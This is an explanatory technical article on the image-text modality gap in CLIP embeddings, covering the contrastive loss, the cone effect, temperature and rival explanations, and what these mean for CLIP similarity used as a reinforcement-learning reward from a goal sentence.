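# The image-text modality gap in CLIP embeddings and its effect on similarity rewards

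## CLIP, cosine similarity and rewards from text goals

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Training pushes the two lists to point in similar directions when the text belongs to the image, so their similarity is a single number that measures how well any sentence fits any picture. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, have used this number as the reward. They write the goal of a task as a sentence, take a picture of what a robot is doing, and reward the robot according to how well the two match.

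Raw cosine similarity is an odd reward. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap, and good and bad states get similar scores, far below the maximum. Much of this comes from what CLIP's training does and does not constrain.

### Two encoders and one space

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied each one. The image encoder takes in a grid of pixels, 224 by 224 in most versions. It is either a ResNet (a convolutional network) or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them together. The encoder outputs a feature vector, which a learned matrix maps into the shared space. This space has 512 dimensions in ViT-B/32, a small and popular version.

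The text encoder is a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It takes in lower-cased text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), puts a marker at each end, and outputs the network's state at the closing marker. A second learned matrix maps that state into the same 512 dimensions. The encoder reads at most 77 tokens, which is enough for a goal like "a humanoid robot kneeling" but not for a page of instructions, and any later text has no effect on the embedding. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compared real captions with altered ones for about 22,000 pairs, with captions averaging 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the alteration fell beyond the 77-token limit, so the CLIP score did not change.

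CLIP then divides each vector by its length, so every embedding has length one. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so if lengths could vary, an image with a long vector would get extreme scores with many different captions, whatever it depicted. For vectors of length one, the dot product equals the cosine. This value, called the cosine similarity, ranges from -1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). The embeddings all lie on a sphere of radius one, where the squared distance between two points $x$ and $y$ is $2(1 - x \cdot y)$, so similarity and distance each determine the other.

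*A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (2025) points out that applying the same rotation to all image and text embeddings also leaves every cosine similarity unchanged. The training objective therefore depends only on the positions of embeddings relative to one another, and it doesn't give any individual coordinate of a CLIP embedding a fixed meaning.

### The contrastive loss

Training works on batches of $N$ matching pairs, with $N$ = 32,768 for CLIP. The similarities of every image in the batch with every text fill a square table. The $N$ matching pairs lie on its diagonal and the other entries, a little over a billion of them, are mismatches. Writing $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $y_j$ for that of text $j$ and $\tau$ for a positive number, the temperature, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, give the loss in two halves:

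$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{T \to I} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_j \cdot y_i/\tau)}$$

Training minimises the average of the two. The fraction in the first half is the probability that the model assigns to the right text for image $i$, out of all the texts in the batch. The fraction in the second half is the probability that it assigns to the right image for text $i$, out of all the images. The loss is small when these probabilities are close to 1.

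CLIP divides the cosines by a small temperature $\tau$ to stretch their narrow range. If $\tau$ were 1, even in the best conceivable table, with 1 on the diagonal and -1 everywhere else, each right answer would outweigh each wrong one only by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. Against 32,767 wrong answers, the right one would get a probability of roughly 0.02%. Radford and colleagues let the model learn the temperature, starting from 0.07, and capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100 because training became unstable above that. The released model is at the cap, with $\tau$ = 1/100.

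Subtracting the same constant $b$ from every similarity in the table multiplies every exponential in the numerator and denominator by $\exp(-b/\tau)$. This factor cancels, so the loss doesn't change. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran into this in *UniCLIP* when they wanted the model to learn a threshold $b$ above which a pair would count as a match. The gradient of such a loss with respect to $b$ is always zero, so the model can't learn it. A batch in which matches score 0.90 and mismatches 0.75 has the same loss as one in which matches score 0.30 and mismatches 0.15.

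At a temperature of 1/100 and with CLIP's batch size, a match gets half of the probability if its cosine similarity is about 0.10 higher than that of every mismatch, and 99% if it is 0.15 higher (simple arithmetic from the formula). With a difference of 0.15, the loss is 0.01 whether the match itself scores 0.3 or 0.9.

CLIP's loss sets no target similarity for matching pairs, so a perfect model need not give every match a 1, although people often describe the objective as maximising the similarity of matching pairs and minimising that of the rest. Raising one match's similarity while everything else stays fixed always lowers the loss, but the gradient is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability already assigned to the right answer, so it becomes small once the match is well ahead of the mismatches. Lowering the similarity of the mismatches reduces the loss equally well.

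This doesn't affect CLIP's usual applications. To classify a photograph, Radford and colleagues embed one sentence per category ("A photo of a" followed by the label) and pick the sentence with the highest similarity. Only the order of the scores matters for this task, and CLIP's loss trains that order. Their best model correctly labelled 76.2% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test of 1,000 categories, without having trained on any of its labelled examples.

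### Reinforcement learning, and a reward made from a sentence

In reinforcement learning, an agent and an environment take turns. At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of all the joints of a simulated robot. The agent picks an action, such as a set of forces on those joints. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward, which is its only information about the designer's goal. An episode is one run from a starting state to the last step. Its return is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and learning means searching for the policy with the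 highest expected return.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, define the text-goal reward in its plainest form. Let $\psi(s)$ be a picture of state $s$, as a camera or the simulator's renderer produces it, and $l$ the goal sentence. Then

$$R(s) = x(\psi(s)) \cdot y(l)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are CLIP's two encoders, including the scaling to length one. In practice the steps are few:

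1. Encode the goal sentence once and keep the result.
2. Render the current state as an image and run it through the image encoder.
3. Take the dot product of the two embeddings and pass it on as the reward for that step.

The learning algorithm does not change. Rocamonde and colleagues used two standard ones, Deep Q-Networks and Soft Actor-Critic. They stored the pictures from past steps in a buffer and computed the rewards in batches, without training CLIP further. In *Reward-Zero*, Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026) measured about 5 milliseconds per frame for a reward of this kind, compared with about 2 seconds for having a larger model describe the frame in words and comparing the description with the goal. Their reward also includes a penalty for similarity to the episode's first frame.

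Because the goal embedding stays fixed, the reward is a weighted sum of the image embedding's 512 coordinates, with weights set by the goal sentence. Radford and colleagues similarly describe the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier. So no goal sentence can reward anything the image encoder fails to capture. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole. The peg is about 2 centimetres across, or about 7 pixels once the image is shrunk to CLIP's input size, and all 7 can fall within one patch of the Vision Transformer.

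The images a text-goal reward compares also differ from those CLIP compared in training. The symmetric loss tends to hide this mismatch because its second half, like the reward, compares many images against one fixed sentence. In training, though, those images came from all over the internet. CLIP learned to match a caption about a kneeling robot to its own picture over pictures of wedding cakes and office chairs. Only rarely did the alternatives include a picture of the same robot, in the same room, half a second before its knees touched the floor.

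### Why anyone wants such a reward

Reward functions are easy to write by hand for some tasks and hard for others. The standard simulated humanoid comes with a reward for standing up that depends on the height of its centre of mass. Kneeling, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position have no ready-made reward, and writing one means describing in joint angles and contacts a pose that a person recognises at a glance. Hand-written rewards are also easy to get subtly wrong, which leads the agent to optimise the wrong thing.

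One can avoid a reward formula by giving a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere, but this still requires a way to detect the goal. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, calls this scheme extremely sparse because the agent gets no feedback on whether it is getting closer until it reaches the goal. The survey's alternative is to map the state and goal into a common space and reward the agent for a small distance between them. The text-goal reward does this with CLIP's two encoders, since a higher cosine similarity on the unit sphere means a smaller distance.

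Other ways of specifying a task require someone to collect data. Learning a reward from human judgements takes many judgements, imitation takes demonstrations from someone who can already do the task, and comparing the current image with a photograph of the goal requires someone to put the scene in the goal state and photograph it. A text goal takes only a sentence, which can describe a state that no one has yet produced and can be replaced to specify a different task.

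That appeal has kept the idea in use. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, presents the cosine similarity between goal and observation as a general way to define rewards. *MVR* (2026) still uses the method of Rocamonde and colleagues as one of its baselines, with a CLIP model chosen to match the size of MVR's video-language model.

### An illustrative example

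The running example from here on is a simulated humanoid with the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling". We assume that images of the robot kneeling have an average cosine similarity of 0.25 with this sentence, and that images of all its other states average 0.22. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

These numbers are fairly realistic. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) measured similarities for fifteen categories of CIFAR100, a collection of small labelled photographs. The average was 0.20 over all combinations of image and label and only 0.26 for the correct ones. The median lead of the correct label over the strongest wrong one was just 0.005. Full captions score slightly higher. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports a mean cosine of about 0.30 (given as 30.48, after multiplying by 100) for the photographs and captions of COCO, a standard captioning dataset. In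 the comparison of real and altered captions above, the median similarity was 0.303 for real captions and 0.294 for altered ones.

Similarities of 0.25 and 0.22 correspond to angles of about 75.5 and 77.3 degrees. The kneeling robot's picture is therefore nearly at right angles to the sentence that describes it, and the standing robot's picture is less than two degrees further off. In CLIP's own loss, the temperature multiplies similarities by 100, so a lead of 0.03 makes one candidate 20 times as probable as another. If a reinforcement learner received the raw similarity as its reward, without this scaling, a robot that stood still for a whole episode would collect 88% of the return of one that knelt throughout.

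## How far apart image and text embeddings lie, and why

Because of the modality gap, CLIP embeds an image far from its own caption even when it matches the two correctly. Researchers have measured this gap in many models and agree on its basic shape, but some of their explanations for it contradict one another.

### Measuring the gap

Liang and colleagues measured the separation by comparing two averages. Take $n$ matching pairs, with $x_i$ the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ that of its caption. The average of the image embeddings is the image centroid, the average of the text embeddings is the text centroid, and the gap vector is the difference between them:

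$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

The modality gap is usually measured as the distance between the centroids of the image and text embeddings. For CLIP, this distance was 0.82 on 5,000 photo-caption pairs from COCO's validation set. It can range from 0, when the centroids coincide, to 2, when all images lie at one point on the unit sphere and all texts at the opposite point. Liang and colleagues found the same separation in models that pair text with videos or medical images, and in one trained on amino-acid sequences.

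The gap is closely tied to average similarities. Multiplying out the squared length of $\Delta$ gives

$$\|\Delta\|^2 = \overline{x \cdot x'} + \overline{y \cdot y'} - 2\,\overline{x \cdot y}$$

where the bars stand for averages over all pairs: images with images, texts with texts, and images with texts, whether or not they match. Liang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.47 between COCO images and 0.51 between COCO captions. With a gap of 0.82, the formula then puts the average image-text similarity at about 0.15. (This is a rough figure, because they took the within-modality averages from the encoders' final layers.) Two unrelated photographs, say of a pizza and a bus, therefore tend to be more similar in CLIP's space than a photograph and its own caption, which average about 0.30 on COCO.

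One can also measure the gap as the angle between the image and text centroids, which doesn't depend on how tightly the embeddings cluster around them. In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), Yi, Douady and Chen found angles of 71 to 75 degrees for CLIP's ViT-B/32 on three image-classification datasets.

### One direction carries most of it

In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) tested whether the gap vector lies along the direction in which pooled image and text embeddings vary most. They computed that direction on one half of the data and checked it on the other half. Their 23 combinations of encoder and dataset covered three sizes of CLIP and two of SigLIP, a similar model from Google with a different contrastive loss.

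The main axis of variation accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the centroids, and its cosine with the gap direction was at least 0.97 in all 23 cases. Position along this axis separated every image from every text, while the second-largest axis of variation separated them poorly and random axes did no better than chance. The axis was nearly the same across datasets in 62 of 63 comparisons. For practical purposes, each model has one fixed direction that distinguishes image embeddings from text embeddings.

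The direction doesn't capture every difference between the image and text clouds, which can share a centre and still differ in shape. Mean-centring subtracts from each embedding the centroid of its own modality, so it reduces the gap vector to zero by construction. After this step, Sharma and Saxena could still detect a difference between the two distributions in 21 of the 23 cases.

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, came to a similar conclusion using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They trained these on six CLIP-like models. Some directions became active for both images and texts, and others for only one. Removing the single-modality directions collapsed the gap. The difference between the image and text centroids explained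 most of the separation, but explaining the rest required the single-modality directions, which carry information specific to images or to text.

*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) finds that a few of the embedding's coordinates account for most of the gap vector's length. This is compatible with a single dominant direction, since a direction can have most of its length in a few coordinates. The concentration is still a little strange, because CLIP's loss stays the same under any rotation of the whole space and so favours no particular coordinate. It must come from something else, such as the architecture or the optimiser.

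### Encoder size

The evidence on encoder size is indirect. Liang and colleagues varied the dimension of the shared space rather than the number of weights in the encoders. They trained four models on Conceptual Captions 3M, a collection of captioned web images, with 64, 128, 256 and 512 dimensions, and the gap was about 0.34 to 0.35 in all four.

In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained every combination of five image encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) and six text encoders (3 to 145 million), always with a 512-dimensional shared space, then embedded 5,000 COCO pairs with each model. Matching images and captions moved further apart as the text encoder grew, but less so with larger image encoders. A larger image encoder also pushed matching pairs apart when paired with a small text encoder, but brought them closer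 together when paired with the largest one.

The modality gap can't be larger than the average of these distances, because the gap vector is the average of the differences $x_i - y_i$ over matching pairs, and the length of an average is never greater than the average length. A larger text encoder therefore raises this upper limit, but the gap itself could still shrink. Char and colleagues also found that larger encoders tend to spread the embeddings of each modality more evenly over the sphere. In the formula above, more spread lowers the first two terms and makes the gap smaller, while a lower image-text similarity makes it larger, so we can't predict the size of the gap from encoder size alone. The gap's one-dimensional character seems to be stable, since Sharma and Saxena found it in the small ViT-B/32, the much larger ViT-L/14, and both sizes of SigLIP.

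### Random networks map their inputs into narrow cones

Liang and colleagues' explanation of the gap begins with untrained networks. Each encoder uses only a small part of the sphere. If each used the whole sphere, the two would overlap and there would be no gap. The similarities between 5,000 COCO photographs in CLIP's Vision Transformer averaged 0.47, and the least similar pair had a similarity of 0.05. Liang and colleagues call this the cone effect, because all the vectors point in roughly the same direction and so fall inside a cone. They calculate that in 512 dimensions, embeddings with an average similarity of 0.56, the figure for an ordinary ResNet image classifier, occupy less than $1/2^{512}$ of the sphere's surface.

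Earlier work had found cones in language models and attributed them to training on text in which some words are far more common than others. Liang and colleagues found cones even before training. With random weights, the average similarity between embeddings was 0.99 for the ResNet, 0.72 for the Vision Transformer and 0.67 for the text encoder. The networks still produced cones when given random noise instead of photographs and captions. In CLIP's trained transformers, the averages were 0.47 for images and 0.51 for text, which suggests that training widens the cones but does not eliminate them.

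The cause is the nonlinear functions between a network's layers. A common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Its output vectors therefore have no negative coordinates, so two of them can never be more than 90 degrees apart. A standard calculation for very wide random ReLU layers without added constants shows that the angles shrink with each layer. Two inputs at right angles (cosine similarity 0) have a similarity of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three.

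Liang and colleagues prove a version of this for layers that also add a random constant to each output. Their theorem covers two fixed vectors whose lengths have ratio $r$ and whose cosine similarity is below $2/(r + 1/r)$, a bound close to 1 when the lengths are similar. One random ReLU layer increases their similarity with a probability that approaches 1 as the layer gets wider. In experiments with simple random networks, they saw almost no cone effect without a nonlinear function. With a sigmoid as the nonlinearity, two layers brought the average similarity to 0.99.

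The theorem covers plain random layers but not the attention and normalisation layers inside CLIP. The evidence for those layers comes from measurements. In one, Liang and colleagues switched off all of CLIP's normalisation layers and still saw image and text embeddings in two separate regions.

The measured width of a cone also depends on the data. In *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026) measured the length of each centroid, which is near 0 for embeddings spread all over the sphere and 1 for identical embeddings. Its square is the average similarity between pairs. For CLIP's image embeddings, the length was 0.69 on COCO-QA, which uses ordinary photographs, and 0.99 on a set of retinal photographs, giving average similarities of 0.48 and 0.97. A text-goal reward compares frames that all show one simulated robot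 in one room, so their embeddings are probably clustered more like those of the retinal photographs and would occupy only a small part of CLIP's image cone.

### Two encoders give two cones

For narrow cones to produce a gap, different encoders must also produce different cones. Liang and colleagues initialised the same architecture 25 times with different random weights, and each initialisation placed the same COCO data in its own cone. They also trained ResNets on ImageNet from different random starts, and the cones were still distinct after training.

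Liang and colleagues explain this with a second theorem, about the variance of a single number in the network's output, which depends on both the input and the random weights. They show that the share of this variance due to the weights is at least as large as the average cosine similarity of the previous layer's outputs. If that average is close to 1, almost all the variance comes from the random weights and almost none from the input. Swapping one photograph for another then barely moves the embedding, while drawing new weights moves the entire cone.

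CLIP's image and text encoders have separate weights, so their embeddings occupy separate cones at the start of training. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space are almost always close to a right angle, which would make the average image-text similarity about 0. The average similarities inside the two random cones are 0.72 and 0.67, so by the formula for the gap, it should be about $\sqrt{0.72 + 0.67} = 1.18$. Liang and colleagues measured a gap of 1.19 in randomly initialised CLIP models.

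### Training at a low temperature keeps the cones apart

Training does not remove the initial gap. To find out why, Liang and colleagues shifted all of the trained CLIP's image embeddings along the gap vector towards the texts, and all its text embeddings towards the images by the same amount. They then rescaled every vector to length one. For each shift size, they computed the contrastive loss on the 5,000 COCO pairs in batches of 50.

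At CLIP's temperature of 1/100, the loss was lowest with no shift and rose as the gap closed. It had a second, shallower minimum where the texts had moved past the images. At higher temperatures, the barrier between the two minima shrank and then disappeared, until the loss was lowest with the gap closed.

The result at 1/100 is weaker evidence than it seems. Training had already adjusted the embeddings to lower the loss at that temperature, so almost any large disturbance would raise it, including one in a direction unrelated to the gap. The change at higher temperatures is more informative. To follow it up, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO at six fixed temperatures: 1/100, 1/50, 1/30, 1/20, 1/10 and 1. The final gap was smaller at higher temperatures. It persisted at the low temperatures and shrank greatly or closed at 1/10 and 1.

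A small simulation suggests why temperature matters. Liang and colleagues placed six images on the equator of a three-dimensional sphere, 15 degrees of longitude apart, with one text for each. They swapped two of the texts, so that each of the two images was closer to the other's text than to its own. Then they moved all the texts together between the pole and the equator. At a low temperature, the loss rose as the texts approached the images. When they removed the swap, this rise disappeared.

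On the globe, the similarity between a text at angle $\theta$ from the pole and an image on the equator is $\sin\theta$ times the cosine of their difference in longitude. For a swapped pair, the wrong text's similarity to the image is higher than the right text's by $\sin\theta \times (1 - \cos 15°)$, which is 0.034 when the texts are on the equator. At a temperature of 1/100, that difference makes the wrong text 30 times as probable as the right one. If the texts move to 30 degrees from the pole, $\sin\theta$ is 0.5, so the difference halves and the wrong text is only about 5.5 times as probable. Moving the texts away from the images scales down all differences in similarity, just as a higher temperature would. That reduces the loss on pairs the model gets wrong and increases it on pairs it gets right, so the distance that gives the lowest loss depends on how many pairs are wrong and by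 how much.

Real training data contains many mismatched image-text pairs, either because the caption is wrong or because several captions in the batch fit the image about equally well. According to Yi and colleagues, *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (Yaras, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also explains the gap mainly by mismatched pairs and the temperature.

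Liang and colleagues separated the effect of the starting position from that of training. They trained CLIP models from scratch on COCO, with a temperature of 1/100 and a batch size of 64, three times under each of two conditions. With ordinary random initialisation, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other condition, they first rotated the text embeddings to match the image embeddings as closely as possible, which cut the starting gap to 0.04. Training then widened it to 0.75. So training produces a gap even when the cones start in the same place, but a smaller one than with an ordinary start.

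### Does the loss create the gap by itself?

Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) argue in *It's Not a Modality Gap* that the gap has nothing to do with having two different modalities. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and trained the pair on 2,048 COCO photographs. Each matching pair was two copies of the same photograph, so no pair was mismatched. They transformed the second encoder's outputs so that the two encoders' cones overlapped at the start, then trained for 1,200 epochs (passes through the data), until the loss reached zero.

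The two sets of embeddings separated anyway. A linear classifier trained to identify which encoder had produced an embedding was 50% accurate before CLIP's training, no better than chance, and 100% accurate afterwards. Fahim and colleagues concluded that the contrastive loss itself produces the separation, and they proposed calling it the "contrastive gap". They point out that CLIP's loss compares each image only with texts and each text only with images. No term directly pushes two images apart, so the embeddings of each modality can stay bunched in a small part of the space.

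The distance between the centroids, however, grew only from 0.00 to 0.06. The experiment's formula squares the distance, so the figure comparable to Liang's would be 0.24. Either number is well below CLIP's 0.82. Two clouds of points in 512 dimensions can be perfectly separable while very close together, so a classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of how far apart they are. The experiment shows that the loss can separate two encoders' embeddings under ideal conditions, but it doesn't reproduce a gap of CLIP's size.

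In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) did get a large gap in a similar experiment. They trained two small Vision Transformers with the same architecture and starting weights. Each matching pair was two versions of one handwritten digit, each with its own random rotation, cropping and noise. They repeated the training at 14 temperatures between 0.01 and 1. The centroids ended 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01. The distance fell steadily to 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09 and stayed about there at higher temperatures. Over the same range, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two encoders apart dropped from 100% to about 50%.

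The table collects the experiments in which the two encoders' embeddings began in the same place.

| Experiment | What the two encoders received | Gap at the start | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, temperature 0.01 | Photographs and their captions | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Fahim and colleagues | Two identical copies of a photograph | 0.00 | 0.06 (0.24 if squared) |
| Mager and colleagues, temperature 0.01 | Two distorted versions of a digit | about 0 | 0.75 |
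| Mager and colleagues, temperature 0.09 | Two distorted versions of a digit | about 0 | 0.07 |

The setups are only roughly comparable because they differ in data, network size and number of dimensions. But both large gaps appeared where the temperature was low and paired inputs differed in ways the encoders could not fully remove. Fahim and colleagues paired identical images, which the model could match perfectly, and the gap remained small.

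Mager and colleagues offer an analysis that fits this pattern. Write $a_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, the loss for image $i$ becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_i \approx \frac{\max_j a_{ij} - a_{ii}}{\tau}$$

At a low temperature, the contrastive loss for an image is approximately the highest text similarity minus the right text's similarity, divided by the temperature. It is about zero if the right text has the highest similarity, and about 2 if a wrong text leads by 0.02 and the temperature is 0.01. A model that can't rank the right text first for every image can still reduce this loss by moving all the similarities closer together without changing their order. The texts then form a tight cluster, and Mager and colleagues identify a tight cluster far from the image with the modality gap.

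The argument explains why the text embeddings cluster tightly better than it explains why they lie far from the images. CLIP's loss doesn't change when every similarity rises by the same constant, so a tight cluster of texts right next to the images would lower the loss equally well. A gap also requires the texts to have a low average similarity to the images, which tight clustering alone doesn't produce. Mager and colleagues' experiments nevertheless support the role of temperature. When they fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on COCO with the usual learned temperature, the final gap was 0.88. With a schedule that raised the temperature from 0.01 to 0.70, the gap was 0.02, although the model became much worse at matching images with captions.

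### Does the loss close the gap?

Yi and colleagues conclude that the cone effect does not cause the gap. They prove that if the encoders can produce any embeddings and the batch is infinitely large, the loss is lowest when each image has the same embedding as its text and the pairs are spread evenly over the sphere, which makes the gap zero. A second theorem confines the images and the texts to two cones of fixed width and considers the pair at their centres. The loss for that pair is lowest when the centres coincide, regardless of where the cones started or how wide they are.

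They attribute the gap to dimension collapse, in which embeddings occupy only some of the available dimensions. In the ViT-B/32 embeddings of COCO, they found that images and texts each left some dimensions unused, and that the subspaces they occupied only partly overlapped. Their third theorem idealises this situation. In three dimensions, it can be pictured as a sphere cut by two planes that pass through its centre at an angle to each other, with images only on the first plane's circle and texts only on the second's. The closest arrangement that training can reach leaves the centres of the two groups separated by the angle between the planes.

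The theorem shows that if the two modalities occupy different subspaces, a gap must remain. It takes the smallest possible angle between the subspaces as given, and doesn't explain why that angle should be large enough to produce the 71 to 75 degrees that Yi and colleagues measured, or why the dimensions collapse in the first place. Fahim and colleagues similarly attribute the gap to embeddings that fill only a low-dimensional part of a high-dimensional space. In their experiments, the standard loss closed the gap when they cut the shared space to three dimensions. The clusters stretched into arcs, merged as rings and finally covered the sphere. In Liang's models, however, cutting the space from 512 dimensions to 64 made no noticeable difference to the gap.

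The theorems describe the lowest possible loss, which a real training run may never reach. Shi, Welle and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Modality Gap in CLIP*, had already attributed the gap to this shortfall, though later papers summarise their work differently. According to Yi and colleagues, Shi and colleagues thought the gap came from insufficient training. Mager and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues concluded from experiments on a three-dimensional sphere that the gap is a local minimum, a state in which every small change raises the loss even though a better state exists elsewhere. Longer training would fix the first problem but not the second. Fahim and colleagues tested the first explanation by training until the loss was zero, and the embeddings were still separable.

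### Do captions contain too little information?

Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap to an information imbalance in the training data, where captions contain much less information than the images they accompany. A photograph of a dog on a sofa also shows the wallpaper, the light and the dog's breed, but the caption may mention none of them. The image encoder processes the image without seeing which details the caption includes, so it can't place every image exactly where its caption lies.

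In the digits experiment, Mager and colleagues gave both encoders the same kind of input with the same amount of information, and a gap of 0.75 still appeared. A large gap therefore doesn't require an information imbalance, though an imbalance could enlarge one. Missing details make captions ambiguous, and ambiguous captions lead to the close contests and errors that drive the squeezing at low temperatures. Dhimoïla and colleagues' finding that image-only and text-only directions account for the gap also fits an imbalance, because those directions hold information that the other modality lacks. But they analyzed a finished model, which can't establish whether the imbalance or the gap came first.

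### Which accounts are compatible

Most of these explanations conflict only where a paper claims to have found the sole cause. Random initialisation gives CLIP a large gap before training. A low temperature, combined with pairs that the model can't match perfectly, keeps that gap open or creates one. Such pairs can come from mismatched images and captions (Yaras et al.) or from sparse captions (Schrodi et al.). The measurements are consistent with all of these causes.

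The claim that the contrastive loss closes the gap and the claim that it creates one are also compatible, since Yi and colleagues describe the best possible embeddings while Fahim and Mager describe the ones training produced. In Liang's from-scratch runs, the ordinary models and those that started without a gap had the same data, loss and temperature. They could also represent the same embeddings, because the final matrix of the text encoder can absorb a fixed rotation. If both had reached the lowest possible loss, we would expect them to have about the same gap. The ordinary models ended with a gap of 1.30 and the others with 0.75, which suggests that at least one of the two did not reach the lowest loss, as the local-minimum account of Shi and colleagues would predict.

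The same runs are evidence that cones do play a causal role. Yi and colleagues show that cones don't force a gap at the optimum, but their starting position changed the final gap by a factor of almost two. Dimension collapse may itself result partly from the random initialisation, in which case it would describe the same cause at a later stage. Initialisation can't fully explain the gap either, since Liang and Mager both got gaps of 0.75 from encoders whose embeddings began together.

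Temperature has the strongest experimental support of the proposed factors. Raising it shrank or closed the gap in Liang's fine-tuned CLIP, in Mager's fine-tuned CLIP and in the digits experiment. Radford and colleagues let OpenAI's released CLIP learn its temperature, which fell to the lowest value they allowed. This suggests that sharper contrasts between similarities would still have lowered the training loss. Because a gap weakens those contrasts, this result fits poorly with the idea that the gap persists in the released model because it softens the penalty for mismatched pairs. The from-scratch experiments used COCO photographs or handwritten digits, which are tiny datasets compared with CLIP's 400 million pairs, so it remains uncertain how much of the 0.82 gap comes from CLIP's random start and how much from its training.

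## Why image-text similarities fall in a narrow band

Rewards from raw CLIP are low, around 0.2 or 0.3 on a scale that runs up to 1, and they lie close together. The modality gap appears in the formula for their average but not in the formula for their spread, so it can account for the low values but not the narrow band, though people often blame it for both. The spread depends on how tightly the image embeddings cluster and on the direction of the goal sentence's embedding.

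### What sets the level

Write $\mu_x$ for the image centroid and $\mu_y$ for the text centroid. Their squared lengths equal the average similarities within each modality, so the previous section's formula for the gap rearranges to

$$\overline{x \cdot y} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\|\mu_x\|^2 + \|\mu_y\|^2 - \|\Delta\|^2\right)$$

With the COCO figures from Liang and colleagues, this gives the rough average of 0.15 from the previous section. As an independent check, *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) compares the length of each centroid with the typical distance of the embeddings from it, using COCO embeddings before they are scaled to length one. The ratio is 0.94 for images and 1.03 for text. Squaring these ratios shows that the centroid accounts for 0.88/1.88 = 0.47 of the average squared length for images and 1.06/2.06 = 0.51 for text. Both match Liang's numbers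 to two decimal places.

The average image-text similarity also equals the product of the two centroid lengths (0.69 and 0.71) and the cosine of the angle between the centroids, so the angle is about 72 degrees. On other datasets, Yi and colleagues directly measured angles of 71 to 75 degrees.

Rotating the whole text cone until its centre pointed the same way as the image cone's would raise the average image-text similarity from 0.15 to 0.49. No rotation could raise it further, because each cone has some width, and even unrelated photographs are only about 0.47 similar to one another. The gap therefore lowers the average similarity, but removing it would still leave the average far below 1.

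The modality gap seems to explain only about half of why matching pairs score so far below 1. The average squared distance between an image and its caption is the squared gap plus the average squared distance that remains after mean-centring, and each unit of squared distance lowers similarity by half a unit. The gap therefore lowers similarity by $0.82^2/2$, or 0.34, which would leave matching pairs at 0.66 if nothing else separated them. They average about 0.30 on COCO, so another 0.36 comes from differences between individual images and their captions. The split is approximate because the 0.30 and the 0.82 come from different papers.

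The low level of image-text similarities severely harms search results when images and texts are ranked together. Sharma and Saxena put both into one search index, where the right answer to an image query was a caption and the right answer to a text query was an image. The unmodified embeddings scored 0.0002 on a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, because items of the query's own modality nearly always came first. In a text-goal reward, every candidate is an image and the sentence never changes, so the low level affects all states equally.

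### What sets the width

Now fix the goal sentence, with embedding $g$, and let the image vary from state to state. The reward is $R(s) = x(s) \cdot g$ and its average over states is $\mu_x \cdot g$, so each state's reward differs from the average by $(x(s) - \mu_x) \cdot g$. Squaring this and averaging over states gives the variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = g^\top C g, \qquad C = \overline{(x - \mu_x)(x - \mu_x)^\top}$$

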